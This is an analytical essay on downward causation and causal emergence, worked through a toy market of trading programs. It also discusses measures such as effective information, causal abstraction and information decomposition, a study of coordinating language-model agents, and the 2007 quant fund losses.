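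The cosmologist George Ellis (2020), in *The Causal Closure of Physics in Real World Contexts*, cites the philosopher Alicia Juarrero for the claim that constraints act as causes. He distinguishes structural constraints, which stay the same over time, from signalling or controlling constraints, which change. If the exchange always accepted at most three sell orders, the constraint would be structural, and the programs would face the same limit in stress and in calm. Only a limit that changes between calm and stress supports the claim that stress restricted the programs.

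### Rules, incentives and selection

Software can enforce a constraint directly, as the exchange does when it rejects orders. A platform might likewise have its software rank posts by an objective, such as the number of replies each is likely to get, and show each agent only the top ten.

Incentives leave every option open but change what each one costs or earns. If the exchange charged a fee for selling under stress, a program whose code ignored fees would sell as before and earn less. Hodgson notes that people who get used to a pattern of behaviour may come to prefer it, but a program with fixed code can't develop preferences this way. The fee would change the selling program's behaviour only if somebody rewrote or retrained it.

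Selection changes which programs are in the market. Suppose a firm runs 100 trading programs and retires the 60 that lose most under stress. The other 40 may well be more cautious on average, so the stress explains why the firm's programs are now mostly cautious. But it doesn't explain why program 17 is cautious, since somebody wrote it that way before the stress began.

*Natural Selection and Multi-Level Causation* (Martínez and Moya, 2011) reviews the same argument among biologists and philosophers about natural selection. Elliott Sober compares selection to a classroom that admits only children who read at third-grade level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room reads at that level, but not how any child learned to read. Karen Neander replies that selection is cumulative. In a version of her example, someone shakes a box until eight numbered balls fall into eight matching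 holes. They could try for a lifetime without getting all eight in at once, but if each ball stays in place once it lands in its hole, the holes gradually fill.

Martínez and Moya accept Sober's point about populations but agree with Neander that selection also helps to create new traits. If the firm only retires programs, Sober's account is enough. If it builds the next 100 by altering copies of the 40 survivors, the earlier stress also helps explain why an individual new program has the code it has. Retraining is more direct, because it changes program 17 itself in response to its own losses. So anyone who says that a volatile market made the algorithms cautious should find out whether their owners retired, copied or retrained them.

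### Gebbie's formal version

Gebbie (2026), in *A Simple Hierarchical Causality Primer*, puts the constraint view into mathematical form. The construction has five parts:

1. *Levels.* Each level has its own components and states. Level 0 is the most detailed. For the toy market, a state at level 0 is a list of what all ten programs did.
2. *An aggregation map.* This function, written Π, turns a lower-level state into a higher-level one. It could add up the sales, for example, or sort the total into stress or calm.
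3. *Transition kernels.* A kernel K(x′ | x) gives the probability of each possible next state x′ when the present state is x.
4. *An actor and its interface.* An actor is something at a higher level with a particular role, such as a regulator or a system of rules. It targets a group of lower-level components through an interface, which may be a rule, a signal, an incentive or a selection criterion. For each higher-level state X, it leaves a set D(X) of admissible kernels, and the kernel that actually governs the target group must belong to that set.
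5. *Event clocks.* Each level counts its own events, so a higher level can update less often than a lower one.

In the market with the limit on orders, Π counts the sales, the actor is the exchange, and the interface is the exchange's rule for accepting orders. When the count is six or more, the probability of more than three sales in the next step is zero under every admissible kernel.

For Gebbie, the aggregation map only describes the system, and the kernels produce what happens next. Top-down causation is only the restriction in the fourth part. He says explicitly that higher-level states don't directly cause lower-level ones.

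Two lower-level states are aggregation equivalent if they have the same higher-level description, such as the same number of sales. They are causally equivalent, for a given actor and higher-level state, if the actor allows the same next moves from both. Gebbie shows with four agents that states can be aggregation equivalent without being causally equivalent.

Each agent is either on (1) or off (0). The higher level records how many are on in the first pair and how many in the second. At each event, the system selects one agent, which switches with probability *p*. The actor adds one rule: when exactly one of the first two agents is on, only agent 1 of that pair may switch.

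| State | Totals for the two pairs | If the system selects agent 1 | If the system selects agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0,0,0) | (1,0) | It may switch off, giving (0,0,0,0) | It stays off |
| (0,1,0,0) | (1,0) | It may switch on, giving (1,1,0,0) | It stays on |

The totals are identical, but the first pair's total cannot rise from the first state or fall from the second. Without the rule, it could rise or fall from either state.

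The higher level in this example updates only at every second event, so the rule can act on an old total. Suppose agent 1 switches off just after an update, leaving both agents in the pair off. The recorded total is still one, so agent 2 remains locked for another event. Similarly, a volatility figure that lags behind the market could restrict trading programs after the conditions that justified the restriction had passed.

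### A rule that names individuals

The rule about agent 2 depends on a total but applies to one particular agent, so it's unclear whether it counts as a system-level influence. The result of the realizer test depends on the effect. If the effect is the pair's next total, it matters which agent is on, so the present total isn't a well-defined cause. But if the effect is whether agent 2 can switch, only the total matters. Agent 2 is locked when the total is one, whichever agent is on, and free when the total is zero or two. A rule can therefore apply to one named component and still depend only on the state of the group. An exchange that barred a single firm from selling under stress would have a rule of this kind.

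A harder problem is that the same moves would be possible without any count. In a pair, exactly one agent is on if and only if the two agents differ, so agent 2 could instead have the rule "don't switch while agent 1 differs from me", which is a rule about a neighbour, like those in version B. A complete table of kernels would be the same for both systems. To find out which one she had, an engineer would have to read the code or send a false total through the interface and see whether agent 2 unlocked.

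So most of the causal claim depends on the interface, and Gebbie's mathematics requires the modeller to know the interface already. He acknowledges this limit, offering a "modelling grammar" and leaving other methods to identify causes from data or, like theories of causal abstraction, to decide when models at two levels agree.

His definition also has the awkward condition that aggregation alone must not determine the restriction. He writes that hierarchical causality matters precisely where the two kinds of equivalence differ. In version A they never differ, since any two patterns with the same count lead to the same next step. Read strictly, the condition would exclude version A, the clearest case of a regime that affects individual programs. It would also fit badly with Gebbie's own starting point, which is that many lower-level states can play the same higher-level role. On a milder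 reading, the restriction must come from a rule and not merely from counting. Version A meets that condition, because six programs having sold doesn't by itself imply that any program has to sell next.

### The earlier model of financial markets

Gebbie had already applied these ideas to finance. *Hierarchical causality in financial economics* (Wilcox and Gebbie, 2014) divides a market into six levels. At the lowest level, agents trade a single asset. The levels above are, in order, the prices that emerge from this trading, the movements that many assets share, the wider economy, the market's structure and regulation, and people's beliefs and ethics.

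They take five types of top-down causation from Ellis and illustrate each with a kind of actor. "Predictors" represent algorithmic causation, in which a fixed procedure turns conditions into outcomes. "Profiteers" represent control towards a fixed goal, "investors" selection, and "traders" feedback control with goals that can change. "Regulators" and "rulers" represent the selection of those goals.

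The lowest level uses an Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets. Each agent sits on a grid and either buys or sells, influenced by its neighbours and by an external field, which represents influence from above and biases all the agents the same way.

This is a natural way to model a market, but it gives little help with a claim about volatility. A field that makes everyone more likely to sell could represent market stress or bad news that reached everyone at once. The equations would be the same, so a good fit to market data wouldn't distinguish downward causation from a common cause. A field also shifts probabilities without ruling anything out. Gebbie's later definition allows for this by counting "weighting" as a form of constraint, but almost any influence on a program changes the weights of its options, so constraint would no longer be a special kind of influence.

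### Whether constraining is causing

If constraining is a kind of causing, Kim's argument applies as before. When the exchange that accepts at most three orders after stress rejects program 5's order, its software does the rejecting, and the software's code, the earlier sales and the other orders are sufficient for the rejection. All of these belong to the component level once that level includes the exchange. If constraining isn't a kind of causing, it shouldn't be called "downward causation".

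Hodgson came to the second conclusion, partly because of an article by Craver and Bechtel, the critics who deny that a mechanism acts on its components. They call an apparent case of downward causation a "mechanistically mediated effect", which combines causal relations within a level with composition relations between levels. Hodgson had never thought that institutions override the causes at work in individuals. He had ruled that out with what he called Sperry's Rule, after Roger Sperry's remark that higher-level control doesn't disrupt lower-level causal relations.

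Auletta and colleagues try to avoid the choice by giving constraints causal power but no effectiveness of their own. This preserves causal closure as they define it, which requires only that nothing violates the conservation laws. But Kim's premise is about sufficient causes. If the exchange's software and the orders it received are sufficient for the rejection, Kim can still ask what the constraint contributes, and saying that it transfers no energy doesn't answer the question.

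Ellis instead denies that the lower level is causally complete. He says that when a higher level constrains a lower one, at best the two together are complete. The ten trading programs are indeed incomplete on their own, but the lower level is complete again once it includes the exchange's software. Ellis also argues from the physics of solids that nobody can derive properties such as electrical conductivity from the basic physics without adding terms that come from the larger structure. Nothing similar seems to hold for an exchange whose code an engineer can read.

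The philosopher Carl Gillett accepts that some determination isn't causal but argues that it still makes a difference. In *Strong Emergence as a Defense of Non-Reductive Physicalism* (2002), he borrows an example from Sydney Shoemaker, in which a knife's shape gives it the power to cut flesh only if the knife is large enough and made of something like steel. The steel determines what the shape can do at once, rather than as an event causes a later one. Gillett suggests that a higher-level property might determine, in the same non-causal way, which powers are had by the lower-level properties that realize it.

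On Gillett's view, the realizers produce the higher-level property, and the property fixes what the realizers can do. He argues that neither has to exist before the other because non-causal determination is instantaneous. But he has to make a major concession by giving up the completeness of physics, which is roughly causal closure at the level of microphysics. In its place, he needs fundamental laws that involve higher-level properties and don't follow from the laws for simpler systems.

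Trading software gives no reason to believe in such laws, but the simpler idea of non-causal determination applies to it. Suppose an exchange cuts its largest permitted order from 500 shares to 400. A waiting order for 450 shares immediately becomes too large, even though nothing has happened to the order itself. Non-causal determination explains this change in status but not the order's deletion, which is an ordinary causal process. The order stays in the queue until the exchange's software checks it and deletes it.

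Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes, from *Explaining Behavior* (1988), is more useful. When a room cools and a thermostat turns on the furnace, the drop in temperature is the triggering cause. The electrician's wiring of the thermostat is a structuring cause, because it explains why a drop in temperature turns on the furnace. In version A, the published six triggers program 1's sale. If a firm had retrained the program after an earlier selloff so that it would sell at six, the stress in that selloff would be a structuring cause. The two causes don't compete, since one explains why the program sold at that moment and the other why a six makes it sell.

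This is the best reply for cases of selection and retraining, but Kim could apply his argument to the retraining itself. The firm retrained the program on data from particular trades, and those trades and the training software were sufficient to produce the new code. The realizer test would then have to show whether different trades with the same volatility would have produced the same rule.

It therefore seems best to accept that constraining is a kind of causing, in the sense that it makes a difference. If programs 4 and 6 sell and the other eight hold, the market is calm, and the exchange accepts program 5's next order. If all ten sell, the exchange rejects that order. But if constraining is causing, the exclusion argument has the same force here as it had against other claims about regimes. The constraint view doesn't answer that argument, but it describes the effect more accurately.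 After any of the 386 stress patterns, the next step has at most three sales, so the limit on the total is realization-insensitive, but what happens to program 5 depends on which other programs send orders.

The exchange's rule is also distinct from the stress regime that activates it. Haddad's *Demystifying Downward Causation in Biology* distinguishes cases where the higher level surrounds the lower one, as an environment surrounds an ant colony, from cases where the higher level consists of the lower one. The rule is outside the trading programs, so accepting that it affects them requires no theory of levels. The philosophical difficulty arises only with the stress regime, which consists of the programs' sales.

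### Claims that fit and claims that don't

The account fits best where someone can identify the rule and the options it removes. Suppose a fund has a volatility target of 10% in a market with 25% volatility. If its mandate lets it hold *at most* 40% of its money in shares, volatility constrains it, because it can still choose to hold 10% or 30%. If its program always holds *exactly* 40%, volatility leaves it no choice, and it's clearer to say the program responds to volatility. Reports that volatility is "forcing" funds to sell don't usually specify which kind of fund they mean.

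On Moltbook, a ranking constrains what agents read if their software fetches only the top posts. But it doesn't prevent any agent from writing a rude post, so the claim that the ranking makes agents seek approval needs evidence of an incentive, such as software that feeds vote counts back to the agents, or of selection, such as owners who shut down unpopular agents.

A regime can look like a constraint even if no rule or interface expresses it. In the original version B, which has no limit on orders, the number of sellers can never rise from one step to the next. So none of the 638 calm patterns leads to stress, and an analyst might well say that calm prevents a selloff. Principia Cybernetica Web uses "constraint" in this looser sense. Its example is a snow crystal, whose molecules could have formed many shapes but, once a shape exists, can occupy only the places it allows. The page treats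 the finished shape as an attractor, a set of states that a system can enter but not leave. Calm in version B is also an attractor.

But calm doesn't take any option away from an individual program in version B. Each program still sells after a calm step if both its neighbours sold. The limit on the total follows from the ten neighbour rules alone, and no component checks whether the market is calm. An analyst who credits the calm with preventing a selloff has correctly predicted the market's behaviour, but an exchange that relied on the calm for protection would lose that protection as soon as somebody changed the programs' rules.

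## Comparing causal strength at two levels

Stress determines what every program does next in version A of the toy market, but only roughly predicts it in version B. Researchers have developed several formal tools for comparing levels in this way. The three main ones need different information and support different conclusions.

| Tool | What you need | What a positive result tells you |
|---|---|---|
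| Effective information | The probability of every next state from every present state, and a way to group the states | The groups scored higher than the detailed states |
| Causal abstraction | A detailed causal model, a simpler one, and a translation between them | The simpler model correctly predicts what interventions do |
| Information decomposition | Records of the system over time, and a system-level variable | The variable predicts something that no single component predicts |

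The first two require the programs' rules, or experiments thorough enough to replace them. The third needs only records, so it is the easiest to apply to a real market, but it has the weakest connection to causation.

### Effective information

Mutual information measures how much you learn about one thing by finding out another. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. In 2013, Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi used it to compare causal strength at different levels. Their measure, effective information, is the mutual information between a system's present state and its next state when an experimenter sets the present state at random, with every state equally likely. To score a higher level, you group the states and make every group equally likely. If the groups score higher than the detailed states, Hoel and his colleagues call this causal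 emergence.

In version A, 386 of the 1,024 patterns lead to ten sales and the other 638 lead to none. If every pattern is equally likely, the chance of ten sales is 37.7%. Nothing in the rules is random, so the effective information is just the uncertainty about which of the two results will occur:

−0.377 log₂ 0.377 − 0.623 log₂ 0.623 = 0.956 bits

For the two regimes, the experimenter creates stress half the time and calm half the time. Stress always leads to stress and calm to calm, so the result is as uncertain as a fair coin toss and the score is 1 bit, which is 0.044 bits higher than the score for the patterns.

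The system-level variable scores higher on causal strength than the pattern that realizes it only because the two are weighted differently, so the higher score does not answer Kim. Stress occurs in 37.7% of the trials when the patterns are equally likely and in 50% when the regimes are equally likely. If you give the regimes the 37.7% weighting, they also score 0.956 bits. If you choose stress patterns more often, so that half of all trials begin in stress, the patterns also score 1 bit.

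In any system, summarising the starting states and results of one set of trials can lose information but can't add any. So the groups can score higher only if the two levels used different sets of trials. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel 2025) lists the equal weighting among the acknowledged problems with the original theory, and cites critics including Frederick Eberhardt, Lin Lin Lee and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

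Hoel still recommends equal weighting at each level. He points out that when we measure how strongly a light switch affects a bulb, we don't weight the switch's positions by the number of atoms involved. Equal weighting is reasonable if somebody can set the regime as easily as flipping a switch, but the engineer in the toy market has to override programs one at a time.

Larger differences in effective information are more meaningful. In version B, the patterns score about 7 bits. The regimes score only 0.09 bits if all stress patterns are equally likely, because only 66 of the 386 lead to more stress. No choice of weights could close that gap, since a variable with two values can't carry more than 1 bit.

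### Causal Emergence 2.0

Hoel's newer theory starts from the fact that effective information is the product of two quantities. One is the size of the description, log₂ *n*, where *n* is the number of states. The other is a score between 0 and 1:

score = determinism + specificity − 1

Determinism is 1 if the present state fixes the next one and 0 if the next state is completely random. Specificity is 1 if the next states are spread evenly over all possible states and 0 if every state leads to the same next state. Causal Emergence 2.0 drops the number of states from the calculation and compares the two levels by these scores.

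Version A has a determinism of 1 at both levels. The patterns' specificity is the 0.956 bits of uncertainty about the result divided by the 10 bits that 1,024 states could carry, so they score 0.096. The regimes have a specificity of 1 and score 1. The gain is therefore 0.904, about twenty times the gain in effective information. If stress has its 37.7% weighting, the regimes score 0.956 and the gain is still 0.86. Hoel similarly finds gains when both levels use the frequencies with which states actually occur.

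With matched weights, the regimes carry no more information than the patterns. The patterns score lower because most of their detail makes no difference to what happens next. If you know that all ten programs have just sold, you can infer that the market was in stress, but not which of 386 patterns it was in. The gain therefore quantifies what the realizer test found in version A.

But the number also depends on detail unrelated to stress. Suppose we add ten programs that always hold at the next step and that the exchange never counts. Stress affects the original ten programs exactly as before, but there are now 2^20 patterns, the patterns' score falls to 0.048, and the regimes' gain rises to 0.952.

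Hoel also uses another form of the score, which replaces determinism with sufficiency and specificity with necessity. Sufficiency is the probability of the effect given the cause, and necessity is 1 minus the probability of the effect without that cause. In this form, the patterns in version A score 0.47 and the regimes score 1, a gain of 0.53. The ten uncounted programs hardly affect this form, so it is a better guide here. But with more than one form of the score, the theory has no single figure for how much the regime adds.

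Hoel divides the credit among more than two levels by following a path from the most detailed description to coarser ones and crediting each level with its increase in score over the previous one. In one of his examples, a system has eight states, four of which have identical probabilities for what happens next. The score is 0.66 for the eight separate states and rises to 1 as the path merges those four. Merging more states adds nothing. Hoel calls a system more complex if its gains are spread over many levels. He compares two similar systems and finds a complexity of 2.07 bits for the one with intermediate structure and 1.67 bits for the one without. These figures depend on the chosen path, which Hoel acknowledges as a limitation. *Engineering Emergence* (2025) instead computes gains on a lattice of groupings.

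The new theory also treats exclusion differently. The original version recognised only the level with the highest effective information, so a regime could exclude the trades that realised it, the reverse of Kim's conclusion. Hoel now finds that counterintuitive. Causal Emergence 2.0 instead divides the causal contribution among levels, and in version A it assigns 0.096 to the patterns and 0.904 to the coarser groupings.

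These numbers show that "stress" fits the distinctions that matter in version A better than any list of sellers does. A follower of Kim could accept all of them and reply that the better description still refers to the same sales. Hoel describes the higher levels as contributing "additional causal power", but he also says that a higher level can do this even if it is fully reducible to the lower one. So the gain can't be evidence of an influence separate from the programs' sales.

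### Causal abstraction

An exchange that wants to predict the effects of a change needs a simple model that gives the right answers, and may not need a measure of causal strength. Paul Rubenstein and colleagues (2017) and Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern (2019) developed causal abstraction, which defines when a simple model does this. The simple model is a valid abstraction if intervening on the detailed system and then summarising the result always gives the same answer as summarising the intervention and then looking up its result in the simple model.

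Suppose the engineer forces programs 1 to 6 to sell in version A. If she lets the market run, she sees ten sales, which she summarises as stress. If she summarises first, the intervention becomes "set the regime to stress", and the two-state model also predicts stress. Both methods give the same result for all 1,024 patterns, so the two-state model is valid.

In version B, forcing programs 1 to 8 to sell leads to six sales and therefore more stress, while forcing only programs 1 to 6 to sell leads to four sales and calm. The simple model translates both interventions as "set the regime to stress", so it can't predict both results.

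A claim about one algorithm requires a simple model that includes that algorithm. For instance, the two-state model is valid for version C, but not if it also has to predict what program 8 does next. The requirement is similar to Woodward's conditional independence, but it applies to a whole model at once.

Validity alone is a weak requirement. Liu and Zhang (2026) point out in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* that you can satisfy consistency conditions by collapsing every detailed state into one. If the engineer summarises every pattern as "the market is open", the two routes always agree, but the model predicts nothing of interest. Liu and Zhang therefore define emergence as an improvement in a chosen property under a chosen grouping. On their account, the same system can show emergence under one choice and not under another, so anyone who claims emergence has to state both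 the property and the grouping.

### When a group counts as one agent

People often describe a market or a company as if it wanted something. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) extends causal abstraction to test such descriptions. Its models include the rules behind events, such as an agent's policy or how a reward depends on the outcome, so an experimenter can intervene on the rules too. In its main definition, something is an agent if, for some goal, its policy is always the best response to everyone else's rules. A group is a collective agent if a valid abstraction can replace it with a single agent.

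Their first example is an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, where software learns from rewards. The actor tries to choose the action for which the critic predicts the highest reward, and the critic tries to predict the reward accurately. Neither has the goal of getting the reward, but together they behave as if they had that goal.

Suppose an actor chooses between two actions, each of which can lead to a good or a bad outcome. The first action leads to the good outcome 20% of the time and the second does so 70% of the time. The chance of a reward is 90% after the good outcome and 10% after the bad one. An accurate critic predicts a 26% chance of reward for the first action and 66% for the second, so the actor chooses the second. If an experimenter swaps the reward probabilities of the two outcomes, the critic's predictions become 74% and 34%, and the actor switches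 to the first. A single agent that maximized its chance of reward would make the same choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for any such probabilities, so the single-agent model is a valid abstraction.

The proof covers changes to the outcomes, the rewards and the action, but the single-agent model has no variable for the critic. If somebody tampered with the critic to make its predictions false, the actor would follow them, and an engineer who knew only the single-agent model could not represent what had gone wrong.

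Sharing a goal isn't enough to make a group one agent. In another of their examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and receive the same payoff, which is 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. A single agent making both choices would always pick 1 for both. But if both agents have settled on 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may stay there. They would count as a collective agent if each chose on the assumption that the other would adapt.

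Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated 1,000 citizens in five countries. Each country votes on how much to pollute, and the experimenters change how much individual citizens value pollution, as a tax might. A neural network learned to translate these changes into changes in the preferences of five imaginary agents, one per country. The researchers then tested whether the agents' choices matched the votes in 500 new trials, compared with a baseline that always predicts the pollution levels from before the change.

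| Voting rule | Error of the country model | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens report their preferences, with payments that make honesty worthwhile | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| One randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The first result was bound to be good because that rule maximises the sum of the citizens' utilities, which has the same mathematical form as the imaginary agent's goal. The median result is more informative because nothing guaranteed it. With a random dictator, a country's choice depends on who happens to be picked. The model's failure in this case may come partly from the test, which compares one predicted level with the outcome of a lottery. A model that predicted a range of levels might have done better.

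They also prove that some systems cannot have nontrivial collective agency. If every component in a group keeps the same rule whatever happens to the rules around it, and the simple model preserves all the differences between the group's inputs, then the group is at most a trivial agent, whose policy never responds to its circumstances. This holds in any valid abstraction where every high-level intervention has a low-level counterpart.

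The ten programs in version A are an example if we treat them as one group that receives the published number. They would keep selling at six even if the exchange started fining sellers, so the group isn't pursuing anything in this sense. If their owners retrained them whenever fines changed, the proposition would no longer apply. The proposition restricts only agency, not other kinds of causal influence, so the stress regime can still determine what the programs do next.

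The condition about inputs matters because a careless summary can make fixed code look adaptive. Program 8 in version C sells only when at least eight programs have sold. If stress usually meant six sellers last year and usually means eight this year, an analyst who recorded only the regime would think program 8 had changed its policy.

### What the regime predicts that no single program does

Fernando Rosas and colleagues proposed a test for downward causation in 2020 that uses only records of a system's behaviour. Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, give the formula. In its simplest form, you choose a system-level variable and one component and then calculate:

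Δ = (information from the variable about the component's next action) − (the sum of the information from each component's present action about that next action)

You repeat this for every component and take the largest value. A value above zero counts as downward causation.

The test comes from partial information decomposition, which divides the information that several sources provide about a target into three kinds. Redundant information is available from more than one source, unique information from only one, and synergistic information only from the sources taken together. In version B, for instance, program 8 sells if programs 7 and 9 both sold. Learning what either neighbour alone did gives 0.311 bits about program 8's next action, and learning what both did gives 0.811 bits.

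How much of that is synergy depends on the definition. A widely used rule sets the redundancy equal to the smaller of the two single amounts, which makes the synergy 0.5 bits. Someone who thinks two independent sellers can't share information would set the redundancy to zero, which makes the synergy 0.189 bits. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, accept that no definition is best for every purpose, because some of the properties researchers want are incompatible.

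The formula for Δ avoids this choice, and it gives sensible answers for the toy market if every pattern is equally likely:

| | Information from the regime | Information from single programs, added up | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A, about program 1 | 0.956 bits | 10 × 0.047 bits | 0.484 |
| Version B, about program 8 | 0.068 bits | 2 × 0.311 bits | −0.555 |

Δ compares the regime with single components, not with the full pattern. Because the regime supervenes on the pattern, it can't predict anything that the pattern doesn't. A positive Δ therefore gives no reason to reject Kim's argument.

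It can also come from ordinary sideways causation. In version B, let the system-level variable be "programs 7 and 9 both sold". This supervenes on the pattern, as the test requires, and it gives 0.811 bits about program 8's next action. The two neighbours separately give 0.623 bits, so Δ is 0.189. The test would call this downward causation, but it is just two programs affecting a third. (The full theory has stricter versions that compare the variable with pairs or larger groups, and the result disappears once pairs count.)

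### Why prediction isn't enough

Suppose someone runs version A once from each of the 1,024 patterns and records the two steps. Ten new programs then replay the recordings, ignoring the exchange and one another. Their records are identical to those of version A, so Δ is again 0.484. But if the engineer forces six of the new programs to sell, or publishes a false number, the others don't react. The recording is a common cause of what they do at both steps. The engineer could therefore distinguish the two markets with a single intervention, but not with any calculation from these records.

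The test can also miss a real influence. If version A runs undisturbed from a stress pattern, every program sells at every later step. Nothing varies, so all the mutual information is zero, even though an engineer could stop the selling by restoring calm. Hoel similarly objects that measures based on observed data depend on how much the system happened to vary.

If the analyst has records of many such markets, half stuck in stress and half in calm, the regime gives 1 bit of information about program 1's next action. Since they all do the same thing, each of the ten programs also gives that bit. Δ is then 1 − 10 = −9, because the formula subtracts the same bit ten times.

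Sas and colleagues correct this kind of double counting. Their first correction adds back the information that all the components share, once for each extra time it was subtracted. In this example it would add 9 bits and bring Δ to zero. Δ would still not be positive, because any one program's action already reveals the regime.

They tried the correction on simulated flocks of ten "boids", which steer towards the group, match their neighbours' direction and avoid collisions. They used the flock's centre as the system-level variable and measured causal emergence, whose formula uses that variable's own next value in place of a single component's next action. When the boids didn't avoid one another, they moved in a rigid circle, and the correction raised the average score from −1.39 to 0.66. In a looser flock, the score rose only from 0.63 to 0.78. With every possible correction, the rigid flock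 scored higher than the loose one, which reversed the original ranking.

For six groups of ten real fish, the first correction raised causal emergence from about zero to 0.98, but Δ was still negative, at −1.10. Sas and colleagues take this to suggest there was no downward causation. That goes further than their own criterion, under which a positive value is enough for downward causation but a negative value doesn't rule it out. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, also note that the practical method for detecting emergence gives only a sufficient condition, and that someone has to supply the system-level variable in advance. Another variable might have given a different result for the fish. Sas and colleagues also caution that information measures capture statistical dependence rather than causal mechanisms.

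### Groups of language-model agents

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) applied information decomposition to AI agents playing a guessing game. Each agent names a whole number, and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents don't see one another's guesses or know how many players there are. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total keeps overshooting, so they do better if some adjust more than others.

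In a preliminary run of 7,150 games with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, groups had 3 to 15 agents, and each extra agent cut the odds of success by about 8%. The main experiments used groups of ten under three sets of instructions. One set only explained the game, another also gave each agent a persona, and the third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Riedl also tested models from the Llama, Gemini and Qwen families.

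One of his tests measured synergy between pairs of agents. Another compared how well the group's error predicted its own next value with the sum of how well each individual guess predicted that value. To check for spurious results, he repeated the calculations on data shuffled to break either the link between guesses and particular agents or the timing between agents. According to Riedl and Rosas, both measures were significantly above zero.

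The instructions changed how the groups coordinated. Riedl and Rosas report that the guesses of three agents together predicted the group's later error no better than chance in the first two conditions, but clearly better than chance when the agents were told to think about one another (*p* = 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁴). Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but the combination did (*p* = 0.014). This fits the game, in which agents need a shared aim and different roles.

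None of this measures downward causation. Riedl tests what predicts the future of a pair or the group, whereas Δ concerns what predicts a single agent's next action. He also claims no causal direction beyond the order in time. Because he assigned the instructions at random, the experiment does provide causal evidence about their effects, but they came from outside the group and went to each agent separately.

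The game's "too high" or "too low" message is a plausible case of downward causation. The published message depends on everyone's guesses and is the only information an agent gets about the group. An experimenter could measure how strongly it affects the agents by sometimes sending the wrong message, as the engineer did when she published a false zero.

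## Finding evidence in markets

To find out whether volatility makes funds sell, an experimenter would ideally raise volatility in one market and leave an identical market alone. Nobody can do this with the S&P 500 because no identical market exists. Anyone who traded enough to change its volatility would also change prices, and investors would react to the price changes too. Researchers therefore rely on records of trades, what they know about the programs' rules, and events that resemble experiments, such as a sudden halt in trading.

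Records alone can't solve what the economist Charles Manski calls the reflection problem. *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (Manski, 2006) compares it to watching a person and his mirror image move at almost the same moment. An observer who knew nothing about mirrors couldn't tell whether the image moved the person, the person moved the image, or something else moved both. Watching for longer wouldn't help, because the observer needs to know some optics. Similarly, an observer of trading programs needs to know what inputs each program receives.

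### Three rules that give the same averages

Members of a group may act alike because each responds to what the group is doing, which Manski calls an endogenous effect. They may also act alike because they share surroundings or have similar characteristics, which he calls correlated effects. For programs, shared surroundings include a price feed that sends them all the same error, and similar characteristics include shared code.

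Suppose there are two large groups of funds, each specializing in a different industry. On a particular day, group A's industry has one piece of bad news and group B's has three. The funds in group A have borrowed $1 for every dollar of their own, and those in group B have borrowed $3. Funds in group A sell $20 million of shares on average, and funds in group B sell $60 million. Each of these rules fits the data:

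| What each fund does | Group A's average | Group B's average |
|---|---|---|
| *Surroundings:* sells $20 million for each piece of bad news | $20 million | $60 million |
| *Characteristics:* sells $20 million for each dollar borrowed per dollar of its own | $20 million | $60 million |
| *Group behaviour:* sells $10 million for each piece of bad news, plus half of its group's average sales | 10 + 10 = $20 million | 30 + 30 = $60 million |

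(Funds could reach the totals in the last row over the course of a day by responding to one another's earlier trades.)

More days of the same data wouldn't distinguish the first rule from the third. If each fund sells *a* million dollars per piece of news plus a fraction *b* of the group's average, that average is *a*/(1 − *b*) million dollars. It is $20 million if *a* is 20 and *b* is zero, if *a* is 10 and *b* is 0.5, or if *a* is 2 and *b* is 0.9. Manski (1991) proved a general version of this result in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*.

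But the difference matters to anyone who wants to reduce the selling. Suppose an exchange bars half of the funds in group B from selling. Under the first two rules, each of the others still sells $60 million. Under the third, each sells only $40 million, because the group's average has fallen to $20 million.

Data on individual funds can help if the funds within each group differ. For example, suppose two pieces of bad news each hit the holdings of one fund in group A and one in group B. If funds respond only to news, both sell $40 million. If they also respond to their group, the fund in group A sells $30 million and the fund in group B sells $50 million. Manski showed that such comparisons work only if a fund's own circumstances are related to its group's but not completely determined by them. The comparison also assumes that the groups don't differ in some unrecorded way, such as a lender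 demanding its money back from everyone in group B.

Cohen-Cole (2004) argues that the reflection problem arises only in models with a single reference group, and that it can be solved if people respond to several. A fund might, for example, react both to its closest rivals and to the rest of the market. However, researchers have to know which groups matter, and Manski proved that they can't infer this from data on behaviour. Manski also distinguishes responding to what others do from responding to what they are like. A fund might sell as soon as it learns that its rivals are deep in debt, before any of them has sold.

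Shared code and a system-level cause can both explain why funds sell at the same time. If a hundred funds run the same program and it uses volatility as an input, they sell together both because volatility rose and because they run the same program. Changing either one would change the selling. Shared code is a rival explanation only if the code does not use volatility.

### August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, a number of hedge funds that used computer models to choose shares had unprecedented losses. These funds bought shares that their models rated highly and sold short those that the models rated poorly, which means that they sold borrowed shares and planned to buy them back later. Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row", in a remark quoted by Khandani and Lo, in *What happened to the quants in August 2007?*

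The leading explanation is that some funds cut their borrowing and closed their positions. To close its positions, a fund sells the shares it owns, which lowers their price, and buys back the ones it sold short, which raises theirs. Any fund with a similar portfolio then loses money on both and may have to close its own positions.

Khandani and Lo call their evidence indirect. They calculated what long/short portfolios would have earned if funds had chosen shares by five common measures, such as the ratio of a company's accounting value to its market value. They inferred from these simulated returns that funds began closing such positions in July and continued until the end of the year.

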